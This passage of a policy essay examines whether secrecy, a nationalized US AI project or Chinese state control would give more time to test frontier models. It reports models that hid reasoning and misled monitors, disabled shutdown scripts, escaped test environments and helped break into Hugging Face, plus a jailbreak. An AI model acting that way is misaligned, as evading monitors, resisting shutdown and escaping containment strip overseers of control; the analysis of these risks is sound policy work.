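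Scholars who apply this history to AI disagree about how useful secrecy is. Hatz describes Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got the Manhattan Project's main ideas despite its extraordinary security. Ord therefore rejects plans to postpone safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberations. This already matters for AI, because companies use their most powerful models internally before outsiders know about them. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends deciding in advance what counts as a reportable incident. Such a rule would help most with the near misses that Sagan found units hiding.

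Rivals can also share safety methods when both benefit. In 1962 an American defense official described the new electronic locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. Hatz also cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that such sharing becomes harder as the technology grows more complex, because explaining how a safeguard works can reveal how the weapon works. Washington and Beijing should therefore find it easier to exchange ways of testing AI for dangerous behavior than to exchange safeguards built into the design of a particular model.

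## Whether a government-led AI project would have more time

The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, and some people want frontier AI development to work the same way. If the US government ran the only American project, its managers could pause for tests without worrying that a company six weeks behind would overtake them. *Nationalization* means government ownership of AI development. Under *soft nationalization*, companies stay private, but officials control them through contracts, security rules and legal powers.

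### From a Manhattan Project to ordinary companies

In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought that private companies would struggle to agree on when to slow down and that regulators could not keep up once AI was changing every week, whereas a single chain of command could decide at once to delay a training run by three months. He was not confident that officials would decide well, but he trusted startups even less.

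In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to set up a program like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). A manager who wanted to halt such a project for testing would be arguing against its mandate.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model, because civilians ran Apollo in public. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. He and Chessen fear that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI and provoke a militarized race with China. They put the cost of either program at about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion today. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend more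 than six times that in a single year, so a project the size of Apollo could not outspend them and would have to pool what they are already building.

The government might not need to buy AI companies to stop them from training frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act could let it claim so much computing power that nobody else could train one, although lawyers would contest this.

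*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one merged project with several. Forethought is very unsure which is better, but its best guess is that merging would do net harm, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that soft nationalization would begin with American officials demanding reports and tests. They would then set conditions on who may use a model, and later draw companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. They would seize a company only if those measures failed or a crisis struck.

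In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI with ordinary companies whose shares people all over the world could buy. The host government could block a product, or stop a company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards, but it would promise never to seize the company. Bostrom argues that a nationalized American project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States, whereas owning shares would give rival countries a reason to hurry less.

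His earlier model suggests how much less. Suppose the American leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, which gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. If Chinese investors own 20% of the leading company, Bostrom's example of a limit for any one country, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.25. China would have to cut its own to 0.05 to compete, and a 5% chance of the whole prize is worth no more than the 25% chance of a fifth of it that China gets by letting the leader win. The chance of disaster falls only to 75%, and Bostrom does not expect shareholding at today's level to make rivals give up their own projects.

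He also accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, so officials might have to work inside the company or sit on a board that oversees it. His model would then differ from soft nationalization mainly in its promises to shareholders.

### Washington as customer and shareholder

The United States has no government-led AI project yet. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his forecasts up to May 2026, lists no merger of companies, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for a national project. His forecasts run to 2028, so he could still be right.

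The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared with the Manhattan Project, is the closest thing in name to a government-led AI project. It directs the Energy Department and other science agencies to use AI in research. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, attended its first official meeting that December. The mission gives government scientists better tools, but it does not merge the companies that make those tools or control how fast they train models.

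Soft nationalization has gone further. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). By July officials were also choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

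Talk of government ownership has also grown. In June Trump said that partial public ownership of AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review article treats as contingency planning.

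So far the government has bought shares in suppliers but not in frontier developers. It holds stakes in 41 private businesses, including the chipmaker Intel (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). In November Trump suggested adding Nvidia, but by 1 December he had not raised the idea with the company (EconoTimes (2026), *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*). Bessent opposed it (Charles (2026), *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*). The administration also plans to name more than two dozen "national champions", including OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them sell abroad (Stan (2026), *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*).

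These plans would give the government a financial interest in faster AI but no new power to stop it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the preference for working with companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced its accord in September.

### What one project could gain

The strongest argument for a merger is that it would end the race between American companies. In Gan's model, three racing companies stop slowing down once another month of delay would remove a hazard of only 8.25%. A single company would have no rival, so it would keep slowing down until another month would remove only 0.25%, the same threshold as under a common rule. This result is theoretical, and it doesn't favor a merger over a law that binds all three companies.

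Officials running a government project would also worry about losing to China. Suppose China is eight months behind, and an eight-month delay would turn certain victory into certain defeat. Each month of delay would then add an average of 12.5 percentage points to China's chance of winning. If officials think defeat is half as bad as a catastrophe, they would accept 6.25 points of extra risk of catastrophe to avoid a month's delay. That would still make them more patient than the three companies, but they would be less patient if they thought defeat was more than about two-thirds as bad. An eight-month delay would probably not change the odds that much, so a government project should usually be more patient than the companies.

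But Forethought warns that teams within a single project might race one another. The American bomb program deliberately created this kind of competition in 1952 by opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Merging companies into one project would also end the useful competition that leads them to publish safety research to look responsible and to examine one another's models for faults.

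The case for government security has better evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But Forethought points out that the government could protect several companies, and that spies would probably attack a single national project harder and sooner. Government custody doesn't guarantee security either. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and the WannaCry attackers used one of them the following year.

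A single project would also have one authority able to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how to design it and takes no position on whether to build it. Her proposals include:

- **Pauses:** Work must halt when a model crosses a set danger threshold, and technical staff as well as leaders can call an emergency stop.
- **Checkpoints:** Developers have to make a positive case that the next stage is safe before they begin it.
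- **A board:** Technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, approve or refuse new training runs.
- **Dissent:** Staff can raise a safety concern anonymously through a representative, and managers have to resolve it.

Nobody has tried these rules on a frontier AI project, but they resemble the Navy's rules for submarine inspectors, who cannot be overruled by the officials in charge of the schedule.

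She would also require a report each time a project's *effective compute*, its computing power adjusted for better methods, grows by a set factor. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a factor of two. If the computing power of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute doubles about every 3.3 months. A four-month round of testing would still be running when the next report was due, so the board would have to hold back training until testing finished, or the reports would pile up.

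Officials who have the power to stop a project may not use it. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA flew no crews for 20 months while engineers redesigned the capsule, and it still reached the Moon by Kennedy's deadline. In January 1986 managers launched the space shuttle Challenger although engineers had warned that cold might stop its seals from working, and seven people died. The 1967 halt followed an undeniable disaster, but an AI project would need to stop because of a worrying test result, which is closer to the situation the managers faced in 1986.

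### How it could lose time

A merged project could also move faster. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling American computing power, even without much other help, would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Forethought observes that this could make the country more careful, since a longer lead allows a longer pause. If American companies would have reached the dangerous level eight months before China, the project might reach it 20 months before, enough for five rounds of testing instead of two. But if its managers did not pause, the danger would arrive a year sooner, after a year less of safety research.

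Political deadlines make the second outcome more likely. Forethought warns that if officials merge the companies to beat China, pausing at the crucial time may become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. The warning is about future officials, but the Commission's wording and Hegseth's instruction that "speed wins" support it.

Secrecy would make each round of testing less productive. After Anthropic had tested Fable 5 itself, researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the June export controls. A classified project would admit few outside researchers. It might also exclude many of its own experts, as the controls did when they cut off Anthropic's foreign employees.

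Government testers may be less independent than they look. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If the government also built the models, the same president would oversee both the developers and the people checking their work, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once both built bombs and regulated nuclear safety.

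A secret project would also learn less from ordinary use. If a fault appears once in ten million uses, a public model used 100 million times a day would show it about ten times daily. In a project with 10,000 cleared staff who each use the model 20 times a day, it would appear about once every 50 days, and they might take a year to recognize a pattern. Learning from public use exposes the public to the faults, so it suits small errors much better than dangerous ones.

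Finally, an American project could speed up China's. Forethought expects Beijing to respond by merging its own AI efforts, trying harder to steal model weights, or even blockading Taiwan to cut off American chips. There is some evidence for this kind of reaction. The Cairo Review article reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit military use of its AI. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the Soviet Union's small wartime bomb program into a crash program. He was responding to a bomb America had already used, whereas a publicly announced AI project could alarm China before the United States had gained anything from it. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might even attack.

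### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Some effects of secrecy could occur without a government project. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The models were hard to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or misled their monitors about it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

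These are anonymous accounts of employees' fears and do not establish how dangerous any model is. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point is good because OpenAI had not released the most powerful model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping a model internal also gains no time if the company uses it to build the next one sooner. Customers and most outside researchers would see none of this. Rivals would also see less, which makes it harder for companies to hold back together in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

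On the other hand, keeping models internal protects the public from misuse and stops competitors from distilling them. If every company did this, being a month ahead would win fewer customers, so companies would have less reason to hurry. They would still have some reason, because they could sell products made with the models. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would matter much more under such a policy, since hardly anyone else could check the models.

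### When centralizing pays

Take again a model with 40 serious faults, and a company in the race that completes one round of testing, removes half and leaves 20. A merged project with an eight-month lead has time for two rounds. Suppose that excluding outside testers cuts the share of faults removed in each round from a half to a third, and that an alarmed China halves the lead. The project would leave this many faults:

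| | China does not speed up (two rounds) | China speeds up (one round) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers take part | 10 | 20 |
| Project excludes them | 18 | 27 |

In this illustrative example, the project's gain over the company disappears if China speeds up, even if the project uses outside testers. If China speeds up and the project excludes outside testers, it does worse than the company. All of these figures assume that the project uses its lead for testing. If it doesn't, all 40 faults remain.

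Centralizing is therefore most likely to gain time if the project covers every American frontier developer and if Congress, before the project begins, gives a board the power to stop training. The project should admit outside testers with security clearances and use its pooled chips for safety research before larger training runs. The Chinese government would also need a way to confirm that the project was pausing, or it might hurry anyway. A binding rule on private companies, with similar outside testers, could gain much of the same time and would probably alarm China less.

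A project is likely to have less time if officials create it in a hurry to beat China, set a deadline for it and classify its test results. According to the Cairo Review article, a Chinese breakthrough is one of the events that could push Washington toward nationalization, and officials would be least willing to wait at that point. A serious AI accident at home could instead make them more willing to wait, as the Apollo fire did, and lead to a project whose managers had a mandate to be careful.

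## Whether the Chinese party-state slows or speeds its AI companies

The Chinese party-state restricts its AI companies more than Washington restricts Anthropic or OpenAI, but mostly over what their chatbots tell the public, and much less over faults that could lead to loss of control. It also pays them to spread AI through the economy quickly. American officials who refuse to slow down point to China as if Beijing only urged its companies on.

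### Permission to open a service

China has no single AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* summarizes the main rules for chatbots, which are interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company has to assess the service's security and file the model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before the public can use it.

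An older registration scheme for algorithms is largely a formality. Filing a large model is much harder, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, because the authorities test the model themselves over several cycles. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed this filing, and another 481 applications had registered separately (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*). Each live product has to display its filing or registration number.

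The CAC can take down services that skip the filing, and app stores have to check for compliance. Companion apps also need a security assessment once they reach a million registered users. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* reports that the founder of one service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornography its AI generated.

In February 2026 Beijing's city government said it had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, GMT8 Press (2026) reported. Even two months is longer than either of the delays Washington imposed on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. The filing rule applies to every competitor, so no company loses Chinese customers by waiting while its rivals launch.

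But the rule covers only services for the public in mainland China. It does not stop a company from training its next model while it waits, selling access abroad, or using a model internally. The unreleased OpenAI model that helped break into Hugging Face would not have needed a filing in China. The city also boasted that its 216 filed models were the most in the country, so the local officials who help run the process want it to go quickly.

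### What the tests cover

The security assessment follows a standard, first issued in 2024, that lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions and put a sample of at least 1,000 to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

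A service can therefore pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. That error rate might be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers, but it would be reckless in a test of whether a model resists being shut down. An early version of the standard urged caution about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for either. A bank of questions also would not show whether a model tries to escape from its testers. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

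The wording of Chinese policy supports the same conclusion. In the texts that Guo and Zhang analyzed, "generated content" and "labelling" were among the terms best connected to other important terms. Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated material and a hidden one in the file. The labels help people recognize fakes but give developers no extra time to correct a model.

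The filing system could still be used to hold back models with more dangerous faults. The CAC already examines models before release and can keep them off the Chinese market. Officials could add a test for deception or escape to the standard without a new law. The US government, by contrast, improvised its restrictions on Anthropic from export rules.

### Loss of control in Chinese policy

TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. According to The Straits Times, the first version did not rule out that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern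 about this risk and about abuse of open-source models.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) could cite incidents in which models disabled a shutdown script, hid what they had done from testers, and broke out of a test to enter real systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may lose control of the speed and direction of its progress. Much the same worries led Amodei to call for a slower pace.

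TC260 makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and wants regulators to leave companies room for error. Chinese policy encourages open models, but TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot fix a fault in every copy of one.

The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. That could influence Chinese companies because they depend on officials' goodwill, but outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply the framework.

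China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more specific. They tell developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and they leave final decisions to users. The Straits Times notes that developers may commission outside safety assessments, but China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. The guidelines would make agents easier to stop, but they do not set a minimum time for testing.

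Other measures are still general. The government has written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026), and several cities are trying out ethics reviews. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law calls for more safety oversight, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it gives developers no new binding duties. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that lawmakers put AI legislation in their 2025 and 2026 work plans without publishing an official draft.

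On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for AI's whole life cycle (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). If those standards cover training and internal use, they will apply to the models that the 2023 measures leave out. This would be the most important change in Chinese AI rules for correction time, so it will be worth checking whether the first official draft covers both stages.

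### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese companies have mostly released models without saying much about their dangers. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

Safety promises had done little to change this. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek was absent from the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, set a better example by publishing a plan for reducing frontier risks and results from its own tests.

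Companies did more in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke gives these examples:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages.
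- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

These changes are real, and some have a commercial cost, since weakening a model's hacking ability removes something customers might pay for. They are also recent and voluntary. An outside assessment creates extra time only if the company will delay a release over a bad result, and none of these examples shows a company abandoning a model.

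Chinese researchers have found many safety problems in AI models. Thorbecke mentions a Shanghai laboratory that tested five leading open-weight models and found early components of loss of control in them. Concordia AI, a safety organization that runs its own tests, reported in a May 2026 headline in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating.

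Official testers have been slower to treat the danger as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. In February 2026, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Chinese companies can register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

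### Party branches, small shareholdings and travel

Officials also influence companies in ways other than filing. Party rules call for a branch in any organization with at least three Party members, so most large technology companies have one. The state also buys small stakes that carry unusual powers. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

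DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and its valuation rests partly on expected state support. Such a company has less to fear from losing customers, which could make it more patient, but it would find it hard to refuse if officials wanted it to hurry.

Beijing can also stop people and technology from leaving. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Such restrictions protect secrets and keep talent at home, but make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to compare safety methods.

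The crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 showed how quickly officials can act. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before it was due to raise more than $34 billion. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, four days after Didi listed in New York. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion that year, and the company publicly thanked the regulators.

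After this campaign, no AI company could doubt that Beijing can stop it. But officials were trying to curb monopolies and financial risk, secure data and protect the Party's authority, and the campaign frightened investors and entrepreneurs. The government has since courted private companies, and a 2025 law reaffirms their place in the economy. The Cairo Review calls the current approach "state steering" and argues that a nationalized laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind. Beijing is therefore likely to save its harshest powers for a serious incident or a company that defies it.

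### Money, customers and chips

The main policy for speeding up AI is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists the policy's six areas, which include science and technology, industry, consumption and public welfare. The target is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy gives officials strong reasons to promote adoption, but a hospital or factory can meet the target with a model well behind the frontier.

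The state also provides money. Caixin's headlines in October 2026 reported that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, had made a batch of investments, and that the government had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy financing aimed at areas including AI. The AI fund is about a sixth of what Alibaba planned to invest over three years. Cities also offer subsidies, such as vouchers for computing power. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, state support has played a substantial role in the spread of open-weight models but is not the only cause.

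The drive for self-reliance in chips has sometimes slowed Chinese AI companies. Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had delayed a model after failing to train it on them. The government has also discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips. A shortage of good chips lengthens the time between model generations for every Chinese developer, which leaves more time for testing if companies choose to use it. That effect will fade as Chinese chips improve.

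Analysts disagree about how closely Chinese AI companies are tied to the military. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Communist Party collapses the boundaries between the state, the military and private companies, and treats AI as an instrument of great-power competition. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the military industry, and contrasts them with American companies whose models the Pentagon already uses. The Chinese military can download open models without involving the developer, so it can obtain AI without contracts. But the lack of contracts means that military demand probably does not set the pace at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

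### Competition inside China

Chinese industrial policy tends to intensify competition. CSIS explains that the government usually subsidizes whole sectors instead of chosen companies, and that 80% of the competition for this support is local. As a result, total profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. About a third of subsidized industries get support for only one year, so companies have good reason to expand before it ends.

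Chinese AI companies compete hard on price. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free within hours. Asia Society reports that text services still earn little inside China and that foreign demand now drives the companies' growth. Low profits leave less money for safety testing, although foreign business customers might give companies a reason to publish safety reports.

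The effect on speed is less obvious. Chinese companies publish many of their models, and the leader earns little extra from being ahead. In Gan's model, both should weaken a race. Chinese companies may therefore compete fiercely on price and release dates but gain less than American companies from being first at the frontier. On the other hand, CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers that now have formidable models, and each bears only a small part of any harm it causes.

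### Wide use or superintelligence

Most of the Chinese government's statements and spending on AI promote its wide use. In July 2026 a spokesman for the planning agency said AI should develop both quickly and steadily. According to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, the next steps he listed included better models, national sites for trying out applications, and faster work on an AI law. The government therefore also cares about the frontier. Beijing's city government has had measures to promote AGI since 2023, and the state now part-owns DeepSeek, whose founder wants to build AGI.

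Xi Jinping has emphasized human control of AI in his public statements. In a July speech in Shanghai, he said that AI must always remain under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). On 24 September, before his talks with Trump at the White House, he said China and the United States should ensure human control over the development of AI (Life.ru, *Си Цзиньпин*, 2026).

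These statements were easy for him to make, and he did not propose a limit on training. They are still a believable account of the Party's interests. Thorbecke points out that the Party has little reason to let autonomous machines get out of control if they might threaten its grip on power. That doesn't mean the Party would slow its AI companies, because a leader who is confident that the state can control its companies may also be too confident that the companies can control their models.

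Fear of American AI could also change Beijing's aims. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. A security ministry that sees foreign models as weapons might want safer Chinese models, or equally powerful ones. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will tighten its control of Chinese laboratories if it believes an American company has crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.

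### Who can stop a company, and who can stop the government

The US and Chinese governments can both stop a company within days. Washington took Anthropic's models offline within hours in June 2026, and Beijing had Didi removed from app stores in four days. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, but a Chinese company has almost no chance of overturning a political decision in court, so Beijing can keep a restriction in place for as long as it likes.

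Agreement within the government may take longer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes authority over frontier AI as split among many agencies in both countries. China's include the CAC, the industry ministry, the planning agency, the security ministries and the army. An agency that wants more testing may have to overcome one that wants faster adoption, and only the top leadership can settle the dispute.

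No Chinese court, legislature or electorate can force China's leadership to change course. The US Congress can refuse to fund a reckless project, and voters can replace its members. The nearest Chinese equivalent is public protest. In late 2022, the government dropped the "zero-Covid" controls it had defended for nearly three years, within weeks of demonstrations. Xi could halt frontier training without facing a lawsuit or much open lobbying, and the halt could outlast one ordered in Washington. But people who thought it too dangerous to race for superintelligence would have no way to stop him if he decided to do so.

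A Chinese halt would also be harder for foreigners to verify. Americans learned what employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared about unreleased models because insiders talked to Axios. Chinese employees risk far more by talking to a reporter, so Washington could rely less on leaks and would need stronger inspections to trust that China was keeping its promise.
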